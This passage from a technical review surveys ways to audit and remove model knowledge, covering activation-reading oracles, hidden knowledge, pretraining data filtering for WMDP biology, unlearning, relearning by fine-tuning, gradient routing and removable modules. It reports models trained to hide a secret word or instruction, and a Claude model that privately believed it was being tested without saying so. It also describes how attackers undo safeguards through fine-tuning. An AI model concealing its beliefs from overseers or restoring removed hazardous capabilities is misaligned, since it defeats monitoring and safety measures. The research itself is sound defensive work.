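In one test, the examined models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier tool for reading internal states did so 4% of the time. In another test, a model followed an instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool scored 52%.

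A third test comes closer to auditing factual knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people and fine-tuned models on facts about them, such as their favourite foods, sports and countries of origin. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. Asking a model directly works far better than asking an oracle, provided the model is willing to answer.

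An oracle with 14% accuracy is wrong six times out of seven, and its answers give no sign of this. It was not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers when its confidence is low. The examined models may account for some of these errors, since they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Their internal states may not have held the facts in a form that any tool could read reliably.

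An oracle is a language model with knowledge of its own, so it is harder to test on real subjects than on invented people. If an overseer asked an oracle whether another model knew how a virus enters a cell, the oracle might give the right mechanism from its own weights rather than from the other model's internal states. The overseer would have to test the oracle on a model known to lack the subject. Filtering the subject out of the training data is one way to make such a model.

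Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't rely on questions. One copy of a model describes an internal state, which is a list of numbers, in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't explicitly reward a faithful description, only one from which the second copy can recover the numbers.

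Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read models' internal states, because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But the team has moved away from its earlier aim of fully explaining how a network works, so overseers shouldn't expect this research to produce a complete inventory of a model's knowledge soon.

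Even a perfectly reliable tool would read only the states that some prompt had produced. If no prompt involves lighthouses, the model's knowledge of them may not appear in those states. An overseer still has to choose which topics to ask about, as the writer of a question bank does.

### How much is hidden?

Gekhman and colleagues found a sizeable amount of hidden knowledge in their models, whereas Aijaz and colleagues concluded that theirs had hardly any. The studies used different definitions, facts and models, and the definitions account for most of the disagreement.

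Aijaz and colleagues rely mainly on the finding that, for 91–98% of the unknown facts, none of a model's eight answers was right. But eight answers can't reveal a fact that the model produces only rarely. If it gives the right answer once in 100 tries, the chance that eight tries all miss is

0.99^8 ≈ 0.92

So even if a model had stored every one of its unknown facts this weakly, it would never have produced about 92% of them. These would almost certainly include the facts that a model failed to produce in 1,000 tries, which Gekhman and colleagues consider the clearest cases of hidden knowledge. The other study counts the same failures as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

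The probes don't conflict either, because Aijaz and colleagues' probe doesn't look for the right answer. Their evidence does rule out one simple kind of hidden knowledge, in which a model gives the right answer but hedges it. Models did this for at most 0.21% of unknown facts. But the models that reason before answering sometimes reached the right answer and then abandoned it, so at least a few of their unknown facts were in the weights.

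The choice of facts may explain part of the difference. The models in *Inside-Out* got 21% of the questions right with their most likely answer. A typical answer from Gemma-4-12B to the questions about Arab culture was right 8.5% of the time in Arabic and 12% in English. Rarer facts appear less often in training text, so a model is less likely to have stored them, and there should be less hidden knowledge to find. However, neither study compared hidden knowledge of common and rare facts.

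Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and both used Gemma models, though the Gemma models came from different generations. Still, the difference between Gemma and Llama in *Inside-Out* shows that hidden knowledge can vary a lot between models of similar size, and nobody has measured it this way in the larger models that Aijaz and colleagues tested.

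In Arabic, Llama did not know roughly 736,000 of the facts. If the probe's success rate of one in six on never-answered questions carried over, about 118,000 of those would be hidden knowledge. If the rate for such rare facts were one in a hundred, about 7,000 would be. To estimate the actual rate, researchers could sample the unknown facts, collect many wrong answers to each, add the right one, and see how often a probe trained on other facts ranks it first. They should also pair the same names with the wrong questions, to check that the probe isn't just picking out the tidiest answer.

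## Removing a subject from the training text

Data filtering is done before training, whereas questions and probes are used afterward, when it is too late to change the training text. If developers remove a subject from the text, they know in advance that the model will have little chance to learn it. They can also train a second model on the full text and compare the two to see what difference the filter made.

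Few groups outside AI companies have published such comparisons, because each one requires training models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had a $476,000 computing contract for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. The forget domain was the biology covered by WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons.

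### Filtering 410 million documents

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion came from a richer mixture of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and worked answers to questions. Many developers save this kind of mixture for the end of pretraining.

The filter has two stages. In the first, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the forget domain. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every training document for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two. This ordinary text search takes little computing, and it approved 91.6% of the web documents. In the second stage, a small classifier scored how likely each remaining document was to concern the forget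 domain. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they rejected any document that scored above about 1%. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computing as training a model.

Their *strong filter* leaves out the classifier and removes every document that contains two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final mixture. The *weak filter* treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 5.0%. These are the scores in per cent:

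| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, Robust | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, Verified Cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

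Guessing scores 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio. After the standard correction for guessing, the weak filter cut the share of answers the model knew from 24% to 12% on Robust and from 15% to 2% on Verified Cloze. Performance on the retain domain held up well, with the strong filter lowering the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter barely changing it. However, a filtered model also scored seven points higher at guessing the last word of a passage. Removing virology is unlikely to have caused that gain, so these scores evidently move for other reasons too, and a small real loss could go unnoticed.

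The unfiltered model also had fairly limited knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their budget on the filtered versions.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from the 25% that guessing would score, the filtered model kept

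(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

of the unfiltered model's advantage, so about a third was gone. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The effect is real but small, in a model that barely beat guessing in the first place, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

The researchers also compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules, which had an *F1 score* of 0.96. This score combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that get flagged, and 1 is perfect. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94. But when the researchers combined the two in one filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than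 one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A good classifier score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and developers have to train a model to find out.

### Absent or suppressed

Training a model from scratch so that it can't answer questions about viruses is expensive. Developers can instead take a finished model and train it briefly to fail on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with one of the best methods of this kind, *circuit breaking*, which adds a small set of weights and trains them to scramble the model's internal states on text about the subject while leaving its states on other text unchanged.

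The two approaches did about equally well on ordinary questions. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, while filtering did on the cloze version. A tester with only these scores couldn't tell which model had never learned the subject.

Researchers can often distinguish a model whose knowledge of a subject is suppressed from one that never learned it by measuring how much further training each needs to relearn the subject. Training only has to unblock the suppressed knowledge, whereas a model that never learned the subject needs examples of each fact.

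The cleanest test of this idea comes from chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict the next move in recorded games, and withheld one skill, replying to check, from some of them. The replies stayed in the games, but the training program ignored these models' errors on them. Other models learned the skill, and the researchers then removed it in several ways. Among models that were equally bad at answering checks and equally good at the rest of chess, those that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as those that had lost it.

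The difference was even clearer when the researchers continued training without any replies to check. In models that had unlearned the skill by *gradient ascent* (training that raises the loss instead of lowering it), the skill came back almost at once. Within 12 steps, legal replies received 81–91% of the probability these models split between legal replies and moves that left the king in danger. In models that had never learned the skill, this share changed by less than three percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues undid the safeguard called circuit breaking in much the same way, by training on Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on their filtered models.

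However, quick learning doesn't prove that a model once had the knowledge. Marosi and Antal studied chess models that had never trained on replies to check. They could teach the most advanced of these models the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need, or 3–8% counting a short warm-up on other moves. These models had already learned how the pieces move, which is most of what a player needs to escape from check.

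The researchers also taught the models a scrambled version of the rule, in which a fixed code swapped the names of the moves, to test whether this saving was specific to the true rule. New models learned both versions equally fast, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled one. The result was similar for the capitals of countries in a model of seven billion parameters, where a false list took 12 times as many tokens to teach as the true list, compared with 1.3 times in a new model.

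An auditor who measures how much training it takes for a model to relearn a subject needs a baseline. The best baseline is a model of the same general ability that is known not to have been trained on the subject, and only a developer who filters training data can supply one.

### How long a filter holds

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on scientific papers about the forget domain for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model throughout, while models protected only by circuit breaking soon caught up. O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness because they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

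300 million tokens is only about 0.055% of the models' pretraining text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for such a run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Getting the text is the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that experts had selected for research, and they think a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. Text that was actually dangerous might be even harder to collect. A filter should therefore be most effective against people who have the computing power but no specialist data.

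Marosi and Antal tested a harmless subject, the programming language Rust, and restored it for a longer period of training. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text with 97% of the Rust material removed. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model of equal general ability. When they restored the full text, the model made up half the difference, and doing so took only 2.1% as many tokens as the unfiltered model had read before it became that accurate. After extra training equal to 13% of the original amount, 37% of its sampled Rust programs compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

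They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that recovering it takes less data as models improve. Rust may be an easy case, since it has much in common with other programming languages, while a list of virus strains has less in common with the rest of the training text. But the result for capitals suggests that even contingent facts become easier to learn, perhaps because a model that knows a lot about France can connect Paris to that knowledge. However, those models had read the names of the capitals, although they were never trained to predict them, which gave them an advantage over a model whose developers had removed the names entirely.

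A filter also leaves in whatever the remaining text implies about the removed subject. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without checks. When first shown a check, these models ranked the move the human had played above the other legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. The filtered models gave illegal moves far too much probability, so they hadn't fully learned what a check requires, but they had learned most of what makes one reply better than another. This experiment measures Drexler's problem of inference, which is probably especially severe in chess because chess follows from general rules.

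### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or remove each document as a whole. If an article about a farm contains two sentences on salmonella, removing the article also removes the information about farming, but keeping it leaves the salmonella sentences in the training text. Short passages can teach a model more than one might expect. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

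In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping other knowledge, and treated biology as the closest subject to keep. In *loss masking*, a medical token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. At any given level of damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents did.

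To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford measure a *compute slowdown*:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain

Suppose that unfiltered models trained with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 arithmetic operations have losses of 3.2, 2.8 and 2.5 on medical text, and that a filtered model trained with 10^20 operations has a loss of 3.2 (these numbers are invented). An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10^18 operations, so the slowdown is 10^20 / 10^18 = 100.

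The slowdown corresponds to a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 100-fold slowdown means the filtered model is about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with a tenth of the parameters, since √100 = 10.

For Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Dividing 1.8 billion by the square roots of these figures, 5.5 and 84, gives equivalent unfiltered models of about 330 million and 21 million parameters. The second is smaller than any model they trained, the smallest of which has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure is less certain than the finding that token removal caused a much larger slowdown than document filtering.

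The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, because medical loss falls more slowly with size in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. It does still fall, so a larger filtered model doesn't know less medicine than a smaller one.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change, except that token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology. They could still produce medical words but rarely used them correctly, as in "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

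The filtered models could still recognise the subject. A probe separated medical tokens from others almost as well in the larger filtered models as in unfiltered ones, although it was less able to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The models seem to detect that a medical question is unfamiliar despite having little knowledge of its content. Rathi and Radford could therefore train the token-removal model to refuse such questions, and it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did after the same training.

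#### Labels with mistakes in them

Billions of medical tokens are too many to mark by hand, so Rathi and Radford automated the labelling. In the internal states of an open model, Gemma 2 9B, they found 600 features that respond to medical content. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, not just its last word. They then trained a much smaller classifier on a sample labelled this way and used it to mark the rest of the training text.

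Its labels differed from the original ones about 11% of the time. To see how much such errors matter, the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, because a model can learn a lot from a few missed passages.

Developers can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing tokens, which removes more medical text but also more harmless text. In the experiments, larger models made up for much of this loss because they learned more from the remaining text, though very aggressive filters still made models worse at everything. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking tokens than those trained on word-by-word labels. This helps with subjects for which no open model has suitable features.

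### Training against the removed text

Filters normally discard unwanted text, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of it to make the subject harder to learn later. The subject was again medicine. Glarou and Jaggi ranked the training documents by how medical they were and left the top documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, out of ordinary training. They used the most medical of these, which made up 5% of all tokens, as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the negative examples to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

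Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. These are the amounts of text it took, in millions of tokens:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
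| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

RMU, the unlearning method, pushes a trained model's internal states on medical text towards random values. At the largest model size, relearning took about 20 times as much training after DETER as after document filtering. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the tokens the model was pretrained on.

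The amounts for plain filtering are far below the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted. The studies used different subjects and models, and Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was about a seventh the size, but the most important difference is probably how each study measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measure the average loss on medical papers, and much of that loss concerns common terms and the way doctors write, which a model can pick up from a few papers. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, which tests particular facts that a model has to learn one by one.

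Rathi and Radford used the same kind of test of recovery as Glarou and Jaggi, and they too found a modest advantage for document filtering. Their largest model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU needed only 1.5 times fewer tokens to recover than the document-filtered model, but 13 times fewer than the model trained with token removal. The number of tokens needed to relearn a subject is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the model had to pass.

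Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the models' performance on medical exam questions during fine-tuning. This is closer to a test of knowledge, and DETER looks weaker on it. When fine-tuning ended, after 0.08% as much text as in pretraining, their two largest DETER models were still behind the plainly filtered ones. But by then they were no further behind than the token-filtered models. On this evidence, DETER slows the start of relearning more than it limits what a persistent attacker eventually gets. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining it with token filtering, which nobody has yet tried.

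The experiments also show that a model's first score can be misleading. In one version, the training program kept a single running record of past adjustments for both kinds of step. At the end of training, the model's loss on medical papers was 10.99 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with only 0.47 higher when the program kept separate records. Anyone who tested the two models then would have thought the first had far less medical knowledge. But the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, so both models took about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning as plain filtering. The shared record also ruined the model's knowledge of biology.

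DETER complicates the use of relearning as a test for whether a subject was absent from a model's training. Its models' training included thousands of medical documents, yet they are harder to teach the subject than models trained without it. If a model needs less training to relearn a subject than a filtered model does, that is good evidence of suppressed knowledge. Needing a lot of training shows that the subject is hard to restore, which is what matters for security, but it doesn't show that the subject was absent from the original training.

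### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

None of these methods stops a model from using information in the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, asking each with and without the relevant abstract. They had told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them.

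This tests reading comprehension under ideal conditions, since the right passage was always provided and nothing contradicted it. It doesn't show that a filtered model could find the right paper, combine twenty of them or notice what they leave out. The filtered models did slightly worse even on this easy task, perhaps because background knowledge helps a reader. Such knowledge might help much more with a long technical project, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

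If a model can search the web, filtering mainly removes what the model can do without looking anything up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same pages without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for single facts, but it is weaker when the hard part is reading and connecting a large technical literature, because an AI agent can do that much faster than a layperson.

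It also matters who controls the search. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block certain pages, log searches and monitor what the model writes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could even make use of this weakness by giving only trusted researchers a filtered model with access to a database of sensitive biology. Rathi and Radford add that a model with no memory of a subject has to work through it at length in its written reasoning, which gives a monitor more to detect. With an open model, users can connect any search tool, and nobody else sees the reasoning.

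Circuit breaking partly fills this gap because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards in the study stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

### Lost biology and missed text

The strong filter removed far more than necessary. O'Brien and colleagues also made a very light version, which removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to concern the forget domain. That version removed 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for the strong filter. By the classifier's estimate, then, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter removed were probably about something else. The list of terms included "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory b cells", which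 appear in a great deal of ordinary medical writing.

Broad tests can fail to detect the resulting loss of knowledge. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on chemistry and biology questions at the filter setting they chose, but stricter settings lowered it somewhat. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering raised the loss on the right answers to biology questions by 0.44, compared with 0.03 for general subjects. DETER raised the biology loss by 0.59 and token filtering by 1.01, although Rathi and Radford had found only a slight loss with their token filter.

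Better classifiers would reduce this waste, but some loss is unavoidable because WMDP-Bio covers things that gene therapists also need to know. O'Brien and colleagues used the test's coverage to define what to remove, and they acknowledge that a real developer would have to decide where the boundary lies. A developer who wants to keep the knowledge for some users must train a second model, restore the subject later, or confine it to parameters that can be removed.

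Errors in the other direction are harder to see. The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but most of those were either scientific papers or versions of such papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. It might do worse on forum posts or other languages. Even 2% can be a lot of text. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and that 0.1% of them, or 15 billion, concern the forget domain. A filter that misses 2% of those lets through

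15,000,000,000 × 0.02 = 300,000,000 tokens

which is as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning. It would be scattered through the training text, and their filtered models did withstand that amount in concentrated form. But those models had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than other open models of the same size.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse once larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the handful of examples a filter misses. Marosi and Antal's results give some reason to take the warning seriously, since the models they studied needed less and less data to learn a missing skill as the models improved. No public experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a model close in size to today's best.

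## Confining a subject to parts that can be removed

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of subjects. If a vetted biosecurity laboratory needs a model with virology and the public version should lack it, the developer has to train two models, and Anthropic considers the cost prohibitive for the largest ones. Several groups have tried to train a single model on all the text while letting one subject's text change only a marked set of parameters. After training, they set those parameters to zero in a copy of the model. If this works, the copy lacks the subject, and the developer still has the original.

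### Blocking the updates

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In the forward pass of each training step, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program computes the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, that depends on the text.

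Suppose developers mark a few neurons in each of several layers to store what the model learns about lighthouses. When the model trains on the guidebook to Tarn Hollow, all its neurons help predict the next word. But the training program blocks updates to the unmarked neurons in those layers, so only the marked neurons in those layers store the fact that Edda Marrow designed the lighthouse. When the model trains on a page about bridges, the program blocks no updates.

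Anyone with the labels needed for routing could also use them to filter the text, so the advantage of routing lies in text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to a designated place in it. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that place included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", even though they had never routed those words. They call this effect *absorption*.

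An invented example with two parameters shows how this could happen. A model's prediction about lighthouses is a + b, where a is an ordinary parameter and b a marked one. Both start at 0, and the right value is 10. Training on labelled lighthouse text changes only b, raising it to 9. The prediction is then off by 1, and training on an unlabelled page about lighthouses corrects this by raising both parameters equally, to 0.5 and 9.5. Deleting b leaves a prediction of 0.5. If the developers had filtered out the labelled text instead, there would be no b, and training on the unlabelled pages would raise a to 10.

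Absorption requires the marked part to be active while the model reads unlabelled text on the subject. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that sends labelled text on a subject to its own module and all other text to an ordinary module. The ordinary module learned from the unlabelled text on the subject, so deleting the subject's module had no effect unless all the text on the subject was labelled.

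The main test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories, and the model was meant to forget the stories that mention trees or forests. Whenever some of these stories lacked a label, routing removed the subject better than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when more of the text was routed.

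The same problem appeared in a larger test. In a model of 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "influenza" and "vaccine". Deleting the marked neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had come to rely on those neurons for text in general. Briefly retraining the model on web text reversed most of this damage. After further retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

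### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this dependence by making the model practise without the marked parameters. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Marked parameters in the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | On | Marked only |
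| Labelled as retain domain | Off | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | Both |

At the end, the program sets the marked parameters to zero. The masking covers every layer and directly zeroes the update to each ordinary parameter. The earlier method of Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers, and it cut the backward pass at certain neurons, which also distorted the updates to other parameters.

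In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they marked 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. For comparison, a *weak filter* removed the biology articles, and a *strict filter* also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Wikipedia's automatic classifier assigned each article a single topic, so articles on other topics still contained some biology.

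The researchers express each result as a *compute penalty*, which is another way of stating the compute slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured:

penalty = 1 − 1 / slowdown

A 100-fold slowdown is a penalty of 99%, because an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the compute. The aim is a high penalty on the forget domain and a low one on everything else.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
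|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The differences in the top row are larger than they look, since a 95% penalty corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown and a 96% penalty to a 25-fold slowdown. The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, with more general text replacing what the filters removed.

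Masking removed the most biology knowledge. It preserved nearby subjects better than the strict filter did, but much less well than the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues prefer masking because it had a higher loss on biology at any given loss on the nearby subjects during training. A developer who cares more about keeping medical knowledge than about removing the last few percent of biology might still choose the weak filter.

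To test wrong labels, the researchers trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They define *leakage* as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the ordinary parameters as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models had higher leakage. When some English was also mislabelled as Spanish, masking still removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless the labels had caught all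 the Spanish. Masking usually caused a small loss in English.

Spanish is easy to separate, though, because it shares few words with English. An article on vaccines shares most of its words with other medical writing, and nobody has measured leakage for such a case.

The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models did. It needed 350 steps of fine-tuning, or 92 million tokens of biology, to reach the loss of an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps and the weakly filtered one 325, while a model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU needed 50. Since masking had slightly damaged general knowledge, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general loss. The masked model then recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first, before the two curves merged,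 so some of its biology knowledge had remained easy to recover.

### Separate modules for several subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the method to several subjects at once. Their *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM, sit beside the large block of neurons in each layer, the core. The output of a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

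where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of one model. Filtering would need a training run for each.

Text on a subject always updates that subject's module. It sometimes updates the core too, and how often it does so controls how strictly the subject is confined to its module. Roland and colleagues measure the effect with a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When subject text never updated the core, the ratio was 0.88 for subjects whose module was on and 0.69 for those whose module was off. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Updating the core more often therefore makes the full model more knowledgeable, but the model also keeps more of a subject when its module is removed.

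Those figures come from small models trained on children's stories, as do these compute ratios:

| Method | Other stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even models trained with a topic filtered out have a ratio of 0.78, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. GRAM is therefore best compared with filtering, which it nearly matches. This overlap in language is one reason a ratio of 0.77 here doesn't contradict the 99% penalty on Wikipedia biology. The two studies also used different text and worked out an ordinary model's progress in different ways.

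The researchers then trained models of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM again came close to matching filtering, using a fifth of the training compute that filtering needs to produce five versions. But so did a simpler method, which trains the core on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small *adapter*, a set of extra parameters, on each subject. GRAM did better in two situations. Switching on several adapters at once made the model worse at every subject, while switching on several modules did no harm. And in models of 400 million parameters with labels on only half the text, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering. The second result is the better argument for GRAM, because missing labels are normal in real training text.

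Roland and colleagues also compared the methods at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material that they can't get from other text.

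The larger models also resisted retraining better, but the test was easier for them because it used about half a million tokens per subject at every size. That was 22% of the subject's original training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters come from one training run each. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology was oddly high, which the researchers attribute to changing how they combined updates without readjusting the other settings.

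### Removable experts in an existing model

All these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) instead describes how to move a subject within a *mixture-of-experts* model that is already trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 of these experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one expert that it always uses.

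Jin and colleagues counted how often the model used each expert for hazardous and for general text. In every layer, they copied the eight experts whose use rose most on hazardous text and weakened the originals. They then continued training so that hazardous text could change only the copies and the router, and general text had to pass through the original experts. Extra terms in the loss pushed the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

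These are the results for biology in Qwen3.5, in per cent, with MMLU as the test of general knowledge.

| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 82.0 |
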